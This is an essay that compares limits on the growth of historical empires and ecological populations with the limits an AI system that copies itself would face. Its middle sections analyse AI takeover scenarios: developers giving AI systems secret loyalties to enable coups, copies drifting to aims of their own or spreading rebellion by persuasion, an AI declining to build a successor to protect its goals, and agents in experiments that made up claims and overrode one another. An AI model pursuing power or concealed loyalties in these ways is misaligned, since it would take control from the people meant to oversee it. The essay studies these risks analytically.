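A tax collector might gather 100 units, send 80 to the capital and blame a poor harvest. The ruler lives a month's ride away and doesn't know how good the harvest was. If inspectors visit one province in ten each year, the collector is sure to gain 20 units and has a 10% risk of being caught. To deter him, the punishment has to cost him more than 200 units, twice what the whole province pays in a year.

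A ruler could avoid inspections by selling the right to collect taxes. The Roman Republic auctioned this right in some provinces to private companies, which promised the state a fixed sum and kept whatever else they could collect. The state then knew how much it would receive, but the companies had an incentive to overtax the provincials, who might revolt.

Theft by officials limits growth less than one might expect. Suppose that each layer of officials keeps a tenth of the money it handles. If an empire ten times as large needs only about one extra layer, as in the cases that Turchin and Gavrilets studied, it would still bring its ruler about nine times as much revenue.

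Generals are more dangerous because they can seize the whole state at once. A general with enough troops to beat invaders may also have enough to beat the ruler. Distance makes this worse. If orders take a month to arrive, the ruler has to let a general on the frontier make his own decisions, and the general can use that freedom to prepare a rebellion.

Rulers tried to guard against this by moving governors every few years, giving control of a province's soldiers and treasury to different people, or keeping officials' families at court as hostages. Most of these precautions made the empire less effective. A governor who leaves after three years has barely learned how the province works, and two commanders who distrust each other may both hold back during an invasion.

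Choosing an heir is harder still. A ruler with no clear heir risks a civil war when he dies. But a capable adult heir has a reason to hasten the ruler's death, and anyone who wants favours in the next reign has a reason to help. For a long time, the Ottoman sultans dealt with this by letting one son win the succession and kill his brothers. When Mehmed III took the throne in 1595, he had nineteen brothers strangled.

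### Rome's soldiers and their emperors

Between 235 and 284 the Roman Empire had more than twenty emperors, most of whom died violently, often killed by their own men. Persia was attacking in the east while Germanic peoples crossed the Rhine and the Danube, so Rome needed several large armies thousands of kilometres apart, and the emperor could lead only one of them.

In 260 the Persians captured the emperor Valerian. His son Gallienus had to defend Italy and the Danube, and relied on a commander named Postumus to hold the Rhine. Postumus defeated a band of raiders and shared their booty among his soldiers. The official in charge of Gallienus's young son at Cologne demanded the booty for the treasury. The soldiers proclaimed Postumus emperor, besieged Cologne and killed the boy and the official.

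The soldiers wanted an emperor close enough to protect their homes and reward them. Once they had acclaimed Postumus, he couldn't safely decline, because Gallienus was unlikely to trust a general whom an army had called emperor. Gallienus couldn't send his whole army against Postumus without leaving the Danube undefended.

Postumus ruled Gaul, Britain and Spain for nine years without trying to take Rome. In 269 he defeated a rival at Mainz and forbade his troops to sack the city, so they killed him. The Roman emperor Gallienus's own officers had murdered him the year before, while he was fighting a rebellion by his cavalry commander.

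All this harmed emperors more than the empire. Aurelian had recovered the lost provinces by 274. From 284 Diocletian divided the provinces into smaller ones, separated many civil posts from military ones and shared power with other emperors, and the western empire survived for nearly two more centuries. Most usurpers wanted to rule the whole empire, not break it up. Disloyal subordinates remained a danger to emperors, however. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 Roman rulers died violently, though this includes suicides and deaths in battle against foreign enemies.

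### The Mongol heirs

The Mongol Empire broke up for good at a time when no enemy was close to matching it. In August 1259, while its armies were fighting in both China and the Middle East, the great khan Möngke died on campaign in China. The Mongols had no fixed rule of succession, so an assembly of princes and commanders had to pick one of Genghis Khan's descendants.

Möngke's brother Kublai was with an army in China, and another brother, Ariq Böke, was in Mongolia. In 1260 each held an assembly of his own supporters, which proclaimed him great khan. They fought for four years. Mongolia depended on grain from northern China, and Kublai, who controlled that region, won largely by cutting off the supply.

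By then the western part of the empire was beyond his control. A third brother, Hulagu, had taken Baghdad in 1258 and marched into Syria. When he heard of Möngke's death, he withdrew with most of his army, though a shortage of pasture may also have influenced him. The Mamluks of Egypt destroyed the remaining force at Ain Jalut in September 1260. By 1262 Hulagu was at war with his cousin Berke, who ruled the Mongols of the Russian steppe and wanted the pastures of the Caucasus. Berke allied with the Mamluks against him.

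The Mongol Empire split along the divisions its rulers had created to govern such distances. They had given each branch of the family its own army, pastures and taxpayers. This worked while the princes accepted one great khan. Once they disagreed over who that should be, a prince who didn't like the winner could stay where he was, and the winner would have had to march across Asia to remove him. A Roman usurper usually had to fight for the whole empire to be safe, but Hulagu and Berke could each live very well on part of the Mongol Empire.

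The dispute over the Mongol succession stopped any one ruler from controlling everything the family had conquered, but it didn't end the expansion. Kublai conquered southern China by 1279.

### When subordinates refuse

Subordinates can limit a ruler without wanting to replace him. In 326 BCE Alexander the Great, whom no army had ever defeated, reached the river Beas in north-west India and planned to go further. His soldiers had been marching for eight years and refused. He shut himself in his tent for a few days, but they didn't change their minds, and he turned back.

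The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that all tyrants depend on this kind of consent. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and he can watch and strike a whole country only because his subjects lend him theirs. But a person who stops helping while others continue goes to prison, so most people keep obeying a ruler they would all like to be rid of.

Suppose a ruler has 1,500 soldiers, needs 1,000 to hold the capital, and can use the rest to arrest mutineers. If 50 soldiers refuse to obey, the others arrest them and nothing changes. If 600 refuse, only 900 are left, which is too few to hold the capital even if they ignore the mutineers. A soldier who wants to refuse therefore has to guess what the others will do. On 12 March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd mutinied after orders to fire on crowds, and other regiments quickly joined them. The soldiers had probably been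 unhappy for a long time, but now they knew that others were too. Tsar Nicholas II abdicated on 15 March.

The check is strongest when the ruler needs many people and can't easily replace them. Some rulers tried to escape it by buying foreign slaves as soldiers, expecting them to have no ties to the population. But the rulers still depended on these soldiers. In Egypt, the Mamluks, who began as the sultans' slave soldiers, took over the country in 1250.

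Refusal also seldom stops a conquest that the soldiers expect to enjoy. Alexander's men followed him through the Persian Empire, where there was plenty to loot. They refused to go on when it meant fighting more large armies, very far from home, for loot they doubted they would live to spend. A ruler who needs other people's cooperation can therefore still do terrible things if enough of them agree to help.

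### How long empires last

If the harm from distance and disloyalty builds up over time, old empires should be more likely to fall than young ones. Researchers have tested this with *survival analysis*, which doctors and insurers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. For comparison, a person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

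Early results suggested that empires don't become more likely to fall as they get older. In 2011 Samuel Arbesman analysed about forty ancient empires, from 3000 BCE to 600 CE, using sizes and dates compiled by Rein Taagepera. Their lifespans averaged about 220 years and fitted an *exponential distribution*, in which the risk of ending is the same every year, in this case a little under 0.5%.

Individual reigns can follow the same pattern. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow* reports that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 ended at a constant rate, with half of the emperors gone within ten years and half of the remainder within the next ten. An emperor who had ruled for a long time was no safer than a new one, even though he had had more time to get rid of his enemies.

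Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test on 168 empires and again found no clear sign of ageing. The average lifespan was 298 years and the median was 210, close to the 207 expected from an exponential distribution with that average. But failing to detect ageing doesn't prove there is none. The test was also lenient, because Ciliberti estimated the distribution's average from the same data it had to fit.

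In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found that among 324 premodern states, the risk of ending rose steeply over about the first two centuries of a state's existence and then levelled off. A second database, covering 291 societies, gave similar results, according to the website Resilience. Scheffer and colleagues suggest possible causes, including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extract too much from the population. These are guesses, because survival analysis shows only when states ended.

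The rise is worth taking seriously because some states are fragile from the start and collapse early, leaving the sturdier ones in the sample. This alone would make the average risk fall with age. For the risk to rise anyway, many individual states must have been getting weaker quite fast. The early loss of fragile states could also produce a flat curve like Arbesman's, or the levelling off after two centuries, even if every state kept getting weaker with age.

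The results also depend on what counts as an ending. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the larger of the two databases that Scheffer and colleagues used. In that database, an ending can be a complete collapse, a change in the form of government, such as Rome's from republic to empire, or a coup that put a new dynasty on the throne. Ciliberti counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a new one. Many of the recorded endings are therefore changes in who ruled, and the provinces may have kept paying taxes to the same offices.

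In Ciliberti's data, empires that lasted less than about three centuries typically grew to their largest size and stayed there until they ended. Those that lasted longer usually shrank during the last fifth of their existence, but were still fairly big at the end. If the rising costs of overextension usually ended empires, we would expect more of them to have given up their least profitable provinces first. A sudden end at full size looks more like the result of a lost war, a usurpation or a quarrel among heirs. But Ciliberti measured size crudely, by counting the modern countries each empire covered, so an empire could lose several provinces within one of those countries without appearing to shrink.

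Very large states don't seem to have lasted longer than smaller ones. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates the farming states of the Old World, and its very large states last no longer than one would expect of smaller ones. About 30% of the simulated states collapse from within, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest states have few neighbours strong enough to invade them, and all of them collapse from within. This follows largely from the model's assumption that a farming state eventually has more people who expect elite positions than it has positions to give them. A state that could keep finding positions for them, or that didn't need an elite to govern it, might last much longer.

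## Whether copying frees AI systems from the costs of size

A ruler who could be in twenty places at once would not need generals, who might rebel, or tax collectors, who might steal. In the LessWrong discussion about world conquest, Gwern Branwen imagined armies of identical Genghis Khans or Napoleons, all devoted to one cause, and thought they could hope to conquer the world. In a talk, Beren Millidge applied the same idea to AI and added that a system could stay in constant contact with the copies it sent out.

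An AI system could grow far larger than any empire without losing control of its parts if delegation was the main thing that limited empires, and if copies of the system would share its goals and could communicate with it almost instantly.

Copying removes at most part of what stopped empires, because delegation problems were only one of their limits. Those problems split the Mongol Empire and led to the killing of many Roman emperors. But distance also wore down Napoleon's army on the way to Moscow, and an army of copies of Napoleon would have needed just as much food.

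### Rulers who no longer need willing people

Human rulers can't copy themselves, but they might use AI systems that can. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who want to seize power have always needed other people's cooperation, and that AI systems able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check.

The ruler in the earlier example needed 1,000 of his 1,500 soldiers to hold the capital. If machines take over the work of 800 soldiers, he needs only 200, and he loses the capital only if more than 1,300 refuse. If machines do all the work, he can hold the capital even if every soldier refuses.

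A ruler who replaces his soldiers with machines has fewer people to watch, but each of them is more dangerous, because the people who build the machines could make them loyal to someone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that developers could give AI systems *secret loyalties*, so that systems which seem to serve the state would help someone else take it over. A Roman general had to win over thousands of soldiers before he could claim the throne, while an engineer who secretly controlled the army's AI systems might not need anyone's support.

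AI systems could also solve the problem of finding an heir. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years. AI systems don't die of old age, and the institution could store an exact record of its goals in many places and use it to correct any system that drifted from them. Their argument assumes that people can build an AI system that faithfully pursues the goals they give it, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

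### The same weights in different jobs

Copies of a language model have the same *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. But a copy's behaviour also depends on its *context*, which includes its instructions, the documents it has read and the messages it has received. Two copies can therefore pursue opposing goals. In Duffy and colleagues' games of Diplomacy, copies of one small model fought one another because the game made them rivals.

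A copy that governed a distant province would have its own instructions and years of its own memories. *Worse Together* (2026) describes a similar situation on a small scale. In 77 scenarios with five leading models, each agent in a team worked for a different user, and the users had to share something, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. The teams did worse overall than a single agent that served all the users. Where the users had to share a group order or booking, the single agent fulfilled a given user's request about twice as often as the team did. The teams' agents stalled, overrode one another's actions and made up claims. Letting them talk to one another helped, but they still did worse than the single agent.

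These agents had different aims because they had different users, so the result doesn't show that copies serving one master would develop different aims. Some agents have been loyal to one another. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had set to work separately found one another and organised themselves, and some risked their own success to help the group.

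With enough copies, a change of goals that is rare in any one copy becomes likely in at least one. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.1% chance per year of turning to aims of its own, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. One such copy may do little harm unless it commands an army or can copy itself.

A controller could prevent some of this by regularly shutting copies down and starting fresh ones from the original weights. Rulers moved their governors every few years for a similar reason. The drawback would also be similar, because a fresh copy, like a new governor, would lack its predecessor's local knowledge. The copy could read its predecessor's notes, but if the predecessor's experiences had changed its aims, the notes might change the new copy's aims too.

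### Goals that refer to "me"

Copies with identically worded goals can also become rivals if those goals refer to the copy that holds them. Two copies that both want the Sahara to be green want the same outcome, and neither minds which of them waters it. But if each has the goal "I control the Sahara", they want different outcomes, and at most one can succeed.

Philosophers call a goal of the second sort *indexical*, because what it refers to depends on who has it. A lot of human ambition is indexical. In an army of thousands of identical Napoleons, each man would want to be emperor. Gwern avoided this problem by stipulating that the replicas would care no more about themselves than a skin cell does. The argument depends mostly on that stipulation, because copying alone doesn't stop the replicas from caring about themselves.

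Identical copies may have a special reason to cooperate even if their goals are indexical, meaning that each copy wants things for itself. Suppose two copies get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each copy then gets more by betraying, whatever the other does. But if the two are certain to choose alike, the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each, so each has a reason to cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It also gets weaker as the copies' positions diverge, since a copy that runs a power station and a copy that depends on its electricity don't face the same choice.

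*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested whether copies of one model that know they are copies can coordinate without talking. It compared their scores with the *Nash baseline*, roughly what game theory predicts for players who each choose the best reply to the others. In most two-player games, many models beat this baseline, especially where the copies had to choose the same action.

When the two copies had to choose different actions, however, the models with publicly available weights tended to score below the baseline. Similarity hurts in this case because copies that reason identically choose the same action every time, while copies that each tossed a coin between two actions would choose different ones half the time. Larger teams also did worse, and most models scored below the baseline when a team game offered three actions instead of two.

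Whether AI systems have indexical goals will probably depend on how developers train them. Copies may learn the goal of improving their own results if developers reward them individually, or their team's results if developers reward them as a team.

### What teams of agents lose by being teams

Even if copying gave every subordinate the ruler's goals, the ruler and subordinates would still know different things. Officials in the capital can misread even an honest governor's report, and researchers have measured how much this kind of miscommunication hurts AI systems that share a task.

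Early teams of language models performed poorly. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined seven popular systems for running such teams and found failure rates between 41% and 87%. About 37% of the failures were breakdowns between agents, such as ignoring another agent's message or withholding information it needed. Others came from bad system design or from not checking the work. But the models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are far behind those of late 2026.

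Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, isolated the effect of splitting information between copies of a model. They gave one copy everything it needed to solve a puzzle, then gave two copies half the information each and let them talk. They repeated this with 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models. The weakest models lost about half of their success when they worked in pairs, and the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable.

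The pairs that failed often invented facts that neither copy had, didn't ask each other for missing information, didn't combine what they knew, or accepted an answer without working it out again. Instructing the copies to avoid all four mistakes recovered about 38% of the loss. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from poor communication, which better training might also fix. However, the puzzles were artificial, and the teams never had more than two members.

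*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports weaker results on longer tasks, where teams of identical models earned only about 6% of the available reward on average. On the hardest setting, a human pilot earned 22% after playing less than a twentieth of the game. Models that were good at the basic tasks weren't always good at coordinating.

Whether a team of agents helps depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task. One kind had a coordinator, one let its members talk to one another, one did both, and in the fourth each agent worked alone until a final step combined the results. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent.

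| Task | Change in score from using a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Searching the web | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

On a sixth task, operating a computer by typed commands, independent agents gained 2% and teams with a coordinator lost 19%. The average change across all the results was −0.3%.

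In the financial task, one agent could read a company's filings while another read the news. The Minecraft task had no such natural division. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team gave the job to three agents, two of which had nothing useful to do, and used much of its budget on messages.

Anthropic found the same thing when it ran many copies of Claude in parallel on a programming project. The copies easily divided up hundreds of separate failing tests. When they moved to compiling the Linux kernel, which is one huge task, every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Identical workers are especially likely to duplicate work like this because they tend to notice the same problem first.

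Kim and colleagues held the computing budget fixed, so each additional agent left less for the others. Their average therefore doesn't show that large teams are useless. Expansion can bring in new resources, as when an empire conquers a province and gains its taxes along with its problems. For an expanding AI system, the relevant measure is how much another copy adds when it comes with its own computers.

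Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Agensh*. They gave every team of identical agents six hours to rebuild a large program from scratch, so bigger teams could do more work in total. With no coordinator, the agents chose their own tasks, announced them in a shared record and merged their finished work. Their instructions were the same except for an ID number.

Across five programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19% with one agent to 29% with 128. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, it rose from 34% with one agent to 51% with 128 and 55% with 1,024. The first seven doublings of the team added an average of about 2.4 percentage points each, and the last three added about 1.4 each.

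A team of 1,024 agents has 523,776 possible pairs, so it would be unworkable if every pair had to confer. The shared record made most of these conversations unnecessary. Larger teams also organised themselves without being told how. In the team of 128, agents chose reviewers who had worked on similar problems before. In the team of 1,024, some agents specialised in merging the others' work, and an agent that needed a merge would contact several of these specialists and use the first to answer.

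Coordination can add little to the cost of running AI agents. In the design that *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) proposes, the coordinator accounted for only 1.2–2.3% of the cost of running the models, against 6.1–7.4% in a competing design. On one task, making a program run in fewer steps, teams of 7 and 15 workers did as well as a single worker with the same total budget. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), however, found that adding agents to software projects made each agent more efficient at first but less efficient later, as they spent more on coordination.

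Very large teams can still do extraordinary work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 autonomous agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, showed that the equations for fluid flow can break down. A smaller team might also have succeeded, so we can't tell from this result how much the last few thousand agents contributed.

### Why a stronger successor is more like an heir

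Copying lets an AI system do more work at once but doesn't make any copy more capable. To become much more capable, the system may have to train a successor with new weights. Like its own developers, it then has to make sure that a more capable system has the intended goals. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing its goals on intact, the chance that they survive ten generations is only about 60%.

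An AI system that cares about its goals might therefore refuse to build a successor, and stop growing. The more it already controls, the stronger its reason to refuse. Suppose a system controls 10% of the world's resources and could build a successor that would certainly take the rest. If the successor has different goals, the original gets nothing. A system that values each extra unit of resources equally should build the successor if the chance of shared goals is above 10%. If it already controlled 80%, the chance would have to be above 80%.

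So the danger restrains a leader much more than a system that is far behind. Competition also weakens the restraint on the leader. If the leader expects to fall from 80% to 20% because a rival is about to build a stronger system, it should accept any chance above 20%.

An AI system building a successor would have some advantages over human developers. It could use thousands of copies of itself to test the successor, and it could improve in small steps, comparing each version with the last. It could also improve its tools and instructions without changing its weights. But it might be no better than people at working out a system's goals from billions of weights, even its own, and then it wouldn't know exactly which goals it was trying to pass on. Knowing that a successor's goals could differ from the intended ones might not make it cautious either, since human developers know this and still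 build stronger systems.

### How far orders can travel

No message can travel faster than light. On Earth this hardly matters, because a signal in an optical fibre reaches the other side of the planet in about a tenth of a second. The delay is more serious for a controller that thinks very fast, since more can change while it waits. The last column of the table shows how long the wait would seem to a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human mind.

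| From Earth to | One way | There and back | There and back, for the fast mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The far side of the planet | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Mars | 3–22 minutes | 6–45 minutes | 4 days to a month |
| The nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 8,500 years |

On Earth, a central system could approve almost every decision that a human official makes today. Only quick reactions would have to stay local. A car on a motorway travels five or six metres in 0.2 seconds, so the computer that brakes it should be on board.

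A local copy on Mars would have to handle emergencies by itself, but the centre could still set each day's plan, as engineers on Earth do for the Mars rovers. When Mars is at its most distant, sending a message there would seem to the fast mind like sending a rider to a Roman province a couple of weeks away. Roman emperors governed provinces at that distance for centuries, though with some trouble.

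Central control in any ordinary sense would be impossible around another star. News of a rebellion would take more than four years to arrive, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 42 years to get there. The centre would have to send out a system it trusted to keep the same goals without supervision. Millidge suggested that an AI system's territory could expand only to the extent that it solved this problem, and that a system which expected its colonies to diverge might not found them.

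The speed of light might therefore break up an interstellar empire, but it wouldn't stop an AI system from governing all of Earth.

### Cancer as a rebellion of copies

The human body divides its work among roughly 30 trillion cells, all copied from one fertilised egg and carrying nearly the same DNA. Gwern's skin cell is a good example of a copy serving the whole, because cells in the outer skin die to form a barrier that protects the rest of the body. But skin cells also give rise to some of the most common cancers.

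A cell makes mistakes when it copies its DNA. Most are harmless, but some make the cell divide when it shouldn't. Its descendants inherit the mistake and outnumber their neighbours, and further mistakes may help them to spread or to evade the immune system. Within the body, natural selection favours cells that multiply even when this harms the body, although those cells usually die with it.

Bodies have several defences against cancer. Enzymes repair most copying mistakes. The gene *TP53* makes a protein that can stop a damaged cell from dividing or cause it to die. Most human cells can divide only about 50 times, because the protective caps on their chromosomes get shorter with each division. Immune cells destroy many of the cancerous cells that get past these checks. And since each new body grows from a single cell, a cancer almost never passes to the next generation.

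These defences can harm the body. Limits on cell division reduce the body's ability to repair itself, which is probably one reason people age. Mice with an overactive version of the *TP53* protein got fewer tumours, but they also aged early. An overactive immune system attacks healthy tissue. Even with these defences, about one person in five develops cancer.

Elephants seem to get cancer less often than people do, even though they have far more cells. This may be partly because they have about 20 copies of the tumor-suppressing gene *TP53*, while humans have one. Cancer, in which cells multiply at the body's expense, didn't set a fixed limit on the size of animals, because larger ones evolved better ways to suppress it.

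Millidge used cancer as a model for what might go wrong inside a very large AI system. Copies of an AI would be easier to check for damage than cells are, because a computer can calculate a short fingerprint of a set of weights that will almost certainly change if even one number does. A controller can therefore find damaged copies with little computation and replace them. But the fingerprint can't detect a copy whose aims have changed because of its context, so something also has to examine what the copy is doing.

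Such checking uses resources, as it does in bodies. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, one measure of error spread fell from 17.2 to 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work, but overhead relative to a single agent rose from 58% to 285%. The fall in the first measure overstates the benefit, because it reflects the extra work that errors caused along the way. The teams' final error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent.

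Unlike cancer, an AI rebellion could also spread by persuasion. A copy that found a convincing reason to rebel could send it to the other copies, and since they are identical, they might be convinced too.

### How far the ceiling rises

Copying could make the costs of size irrelevant without eliminating them. In the earlier tax example, the rising cost of holding the empire together stopped a careful ruler at 50 provinces. If copying cut that cost by nine-tenths, the ruler would stop at 500. If the world had only 200 provinces, the ruler would own them all before reaching that limit.

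Of the problems that come with overextension, slow messages and ambitious subordinates would shrink the most for AI systems. The evidence about messages is very strong, because the speed of light is known and the Earth is small. Poor coordination still reduces performance, but the loss from splitting information among agents shrinks as models improve, and a team of more than a thousand agents still benefited from adding members. Transport would remain a burden, because although a copy can reach another continent in minutes, the chips it runs on and any army it commands have to travel by ship, aircraft or road.

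The evidence that copies would be loyal is much weaker. In most of the team experiments, the agents shared one task and had nothing to gain by abandoning it, so their cooperation is little evidence of loyalty. A better test would be to give one copy control of something valuable, let it work alone for months, and then see whether it gives back control.

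## Predators and parasites that grow with their prey

Predators and parasites can limit a growing population without noticing its growth, whereas rivals have to notice a growing power before they can combine against it. A species that multiplies provides more food for its predators and parasites, so more of their young survive, and the extra enemies slow its growth. A fox that raises six cubs instead of three because rabbits are common helps keep the number of rabbits down without trying to.

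### Why faster-growing prey don't become more common

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, working separately in the 1920s, described this process with two equations:

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = baNP − mP

*N* is the number of prey, *P* is the number of predators and *t* is time in years, so dN/dt and dP/dt are how fast the two numbers change. The growth rate *r* is how fast the prey would multiply without predators. The capture rate *a* is the fraction of the prey that one predator catches in a year. The conversion rate *b* is the number of new predators that each captured animal provides food for, and *m* is the fraction of predators that die each year.

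The number of predators is steady when births match deaths, so baNP = mP, which gives N = m/(ba). The number of prey is steady when rN = aNP, which gives P = r/a. The prey's own growth rate, r, appears only in the formula for the number of predators.

Suppose the capture rate is 0.01, the conversion rate is 0.1 and the predators' death rate is 0.2. With 200 prey, each predator catches 2 a year and produces 0.2 young, just enough to replace the 20% of predators that die. With 300 prey the predators would increase, and with 100 they would decline, so the prey settle at 200. If the prey's growth rate is 0.5, they add 100 animals a year, which is what 50 predators eat. If the growth rate doubles to 1, they add 200 a year, which feeds 100 predators, and the number of prey stays at 200.

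Breeding faster therefore doesn't increase the prey's numbers in the long run, but becoming harder to catch does. The prey settle at 400 if either the capture rate falls to 0.005 or the predators' death rate doubles.

"Settle" is a simplification, because the populations in this model cycle around these values unless they start there. The prey multiply, then the predators multiply and eat most of the prey, then most of the predators starve and the prey recover. With a growth rate of 0.5, a small cycle takes about 20 years. Over a full cycle, the populations still average 200 and 50. In a large cycle, either population may fall to a few animals. In the equations it always recovers, but a real population that small could easily die out.

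The model also leaves out the prey's own need for food and space. If the land could feed only 150 prey, the predators would starve and food would set the limit. It doesn't account for the fact that real predators get full, that many can switch to other prey, or that both species can evolve. Several of these omissions matter a great deal.

### Killing the winner in the sea

Many kinds of bacteria in the sea compete for the same dissolved food, yet the fastest-growing kind hasn't replaced the others. In *Theoretical models for the control of bacterial growth rate*, Thingstad and Lignell (1997) developed an explanation that biologists now call *kill the winner*.

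A virus that attacks bacteria can usually infect only a few kinds of them. It drifts through the water until it hits a suitable cell or breaks down. If its host becomes ten times as common, the virus hits one about ten times as often. Each infected cell bursts and releases more viruses, so the viruses that infect a successful strain multiply until they limit its growth. Slower-growing strains can then use the food it would have taken.

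Viruses kill a lot of bacteria. *From kill the winner to eliminate the winner in open phage-bacteria systems* cites an estimate of 15–40% of the ocean's bacteria every day, and *Frequent pulse disturbances shape resistance and resilience in tropical marine microbial communities* gives about 20% for marine microorganisms. But the rate varies by location. *Viral Dynamics in the Tropical Pacific Ocean* estimated it at 0.4–14% a day at one station and 1–4% at another. At most depths at the first station, viruses still removed nearly as many bacteria as growth added.

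These totals don't show whether the viruses mostly kill the winners. Connors, Coker and colleagues tested this in 25 experiments over two Antarctic summers (*An Explicit Test of Kill the Winner*, 2026). They diluted seawater with filtered seawater so that the bacteria would meet fewer enemies. One filter removed *protists*, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria, and a finer one removed viruses too. If a kind of bacterium grew faster in the diluted water, its enemies had probably been holding it back.

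Some fast growers fitted the theory. *Marinomonas* lost heavily to viruses after plankton blooms, and *Sulfitobacter* lost heavily to protists. But many other fast growers suffered only moderate losses, while the slow-growing *Pelagibacter* was among the hardest hit, so Connors and colleagues prefer the phrase "kill select winners". The *Pelagibacter* result may fit the theory better than it seems to, because *Pelagibacter* was one of the most common bacteria there, and a virus finds a common host easily however it became common.

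Other evidence is also mixed. *Trade-Offs between Competitive Ability and Resistance to Top-Down Control in Marine Microbes* found that faster-growing marine bacteria died at higher rates, most clearly when both viruses and protists were present. But *Lytic/Lysogenic Transition as a Life-History Switch* cites observations off California in which the common bacteria stayed common, and *‘Boom‐and‐busted’ dynamics of phytoplankton–virus interactions explain the paradox of the plankton* argues that grazers are rarely selective enough to take only the winner, because they choose food by palatability.

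Thingstad has since revised the theory. Thingstad, Pree and colleagues suggest that viruses control the individual strains within a species rather than the species as a whole. A species could then remain dominant for years while its strains rose and fell in abundance, which would explain the observations off California. Viruses would also be a weaker limit on expansion, since they would stop any one strain from taking over but might not stop the species.

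### Why being common becomes a disadvantage

Predators and parasites that multiply on whatever type is common cause *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. Suppose type A grows at 12% a year and type B at 10%, and each loses one percentage point of growth for every tenth of the population it makes up. When each makes up half the population, A grows at 7% and B at 5%, so A's share rises. At 60%, both grow at 6%. Above 60%, A would grow more slowly than B, so its share stays at 60%.

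A large enough advantage overcomes this limit. If A grew at 25% before losses, it would still grow at 15% after taking over nearly the whole population. B could grow at 10% at most, so it would disappear.

Beren Millidge compared frequency-dependent selection to coalition politics. When one species does very well, others come under pressure to evolve ways to counter it, much as kingdoms join forces against a conqueror, but gradually and without any agreement. Millidge pointed out that plankton compete fiercely in nearly uniform water, yet no super-plankton has replaced the rest.

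The two processes can have similar results, but they work differently. Buck-passing, which weakens coalitions of kingdoms, isn't a problem among viruses, because a virus that infects the winner immediately has more offspring. The winner also can't bribe its viruses to stay neutral. But kings can sign a treaty years before an invasion, whereas a virus adapts to a new strain only after encountering it.

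### What happens when the enemies are missing

A plant that crosses an ocean as a few seeds leaves most of its insects and diseases behind. If those enemies were limiting it, it should do better without them. This is the *enemy release hypothesis*. *Exotic plant invasions and the enemy release hypothesis* (Keane and Crawley, 2002) describes it as a common explanation for plant invasions.

Mitchell and Power (2003), in *Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens*, studied European plants established in the United States. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* reports that, across 473 species, an average of 84% fewer fungi and 24% fewer viruses infected each species in the United States than in Europe. The plants that had lost more of their diseases were also more likely to be listed as harmful weeds.

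Insects and other plant-eaters show a similar pattern. In *The great escape*, Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023) examined leaves of 16 European plant species that also grow in Australia, at five sites in Europe and seven in Australia. Leaf damage was about 6.5 times as high in Europe. It was higher there for all 16 species, although the difference was statistically significant for only half of them.

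It is harder to show that plants become invasive because they lose their enemies. *Machine learning with the hierarchy‐of‐hypotheses (HoH) approach discovers novel pattern* sorted 248 tests of this hypothesis and found 105 in favour, 101 against and 42 inconsistent. Studies that compared a species in its native and introduced ranges tended to support it, while those that compared introduced species with natives, or successful invaders with unsuccessful ones, tended not to. Colautti et al. (2004) had already argued against any simple link between losing enemies and doing well.

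*Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* describes a field experiment that tested the effect directly on cheatgrass, an Asian grass that has overrun much of the American West. In western Asia, seed-eating rodents reduced the number of seedlings by nearly 60%. In the Great Basin Desert, where the grass is an invader, rodents had no such effect.

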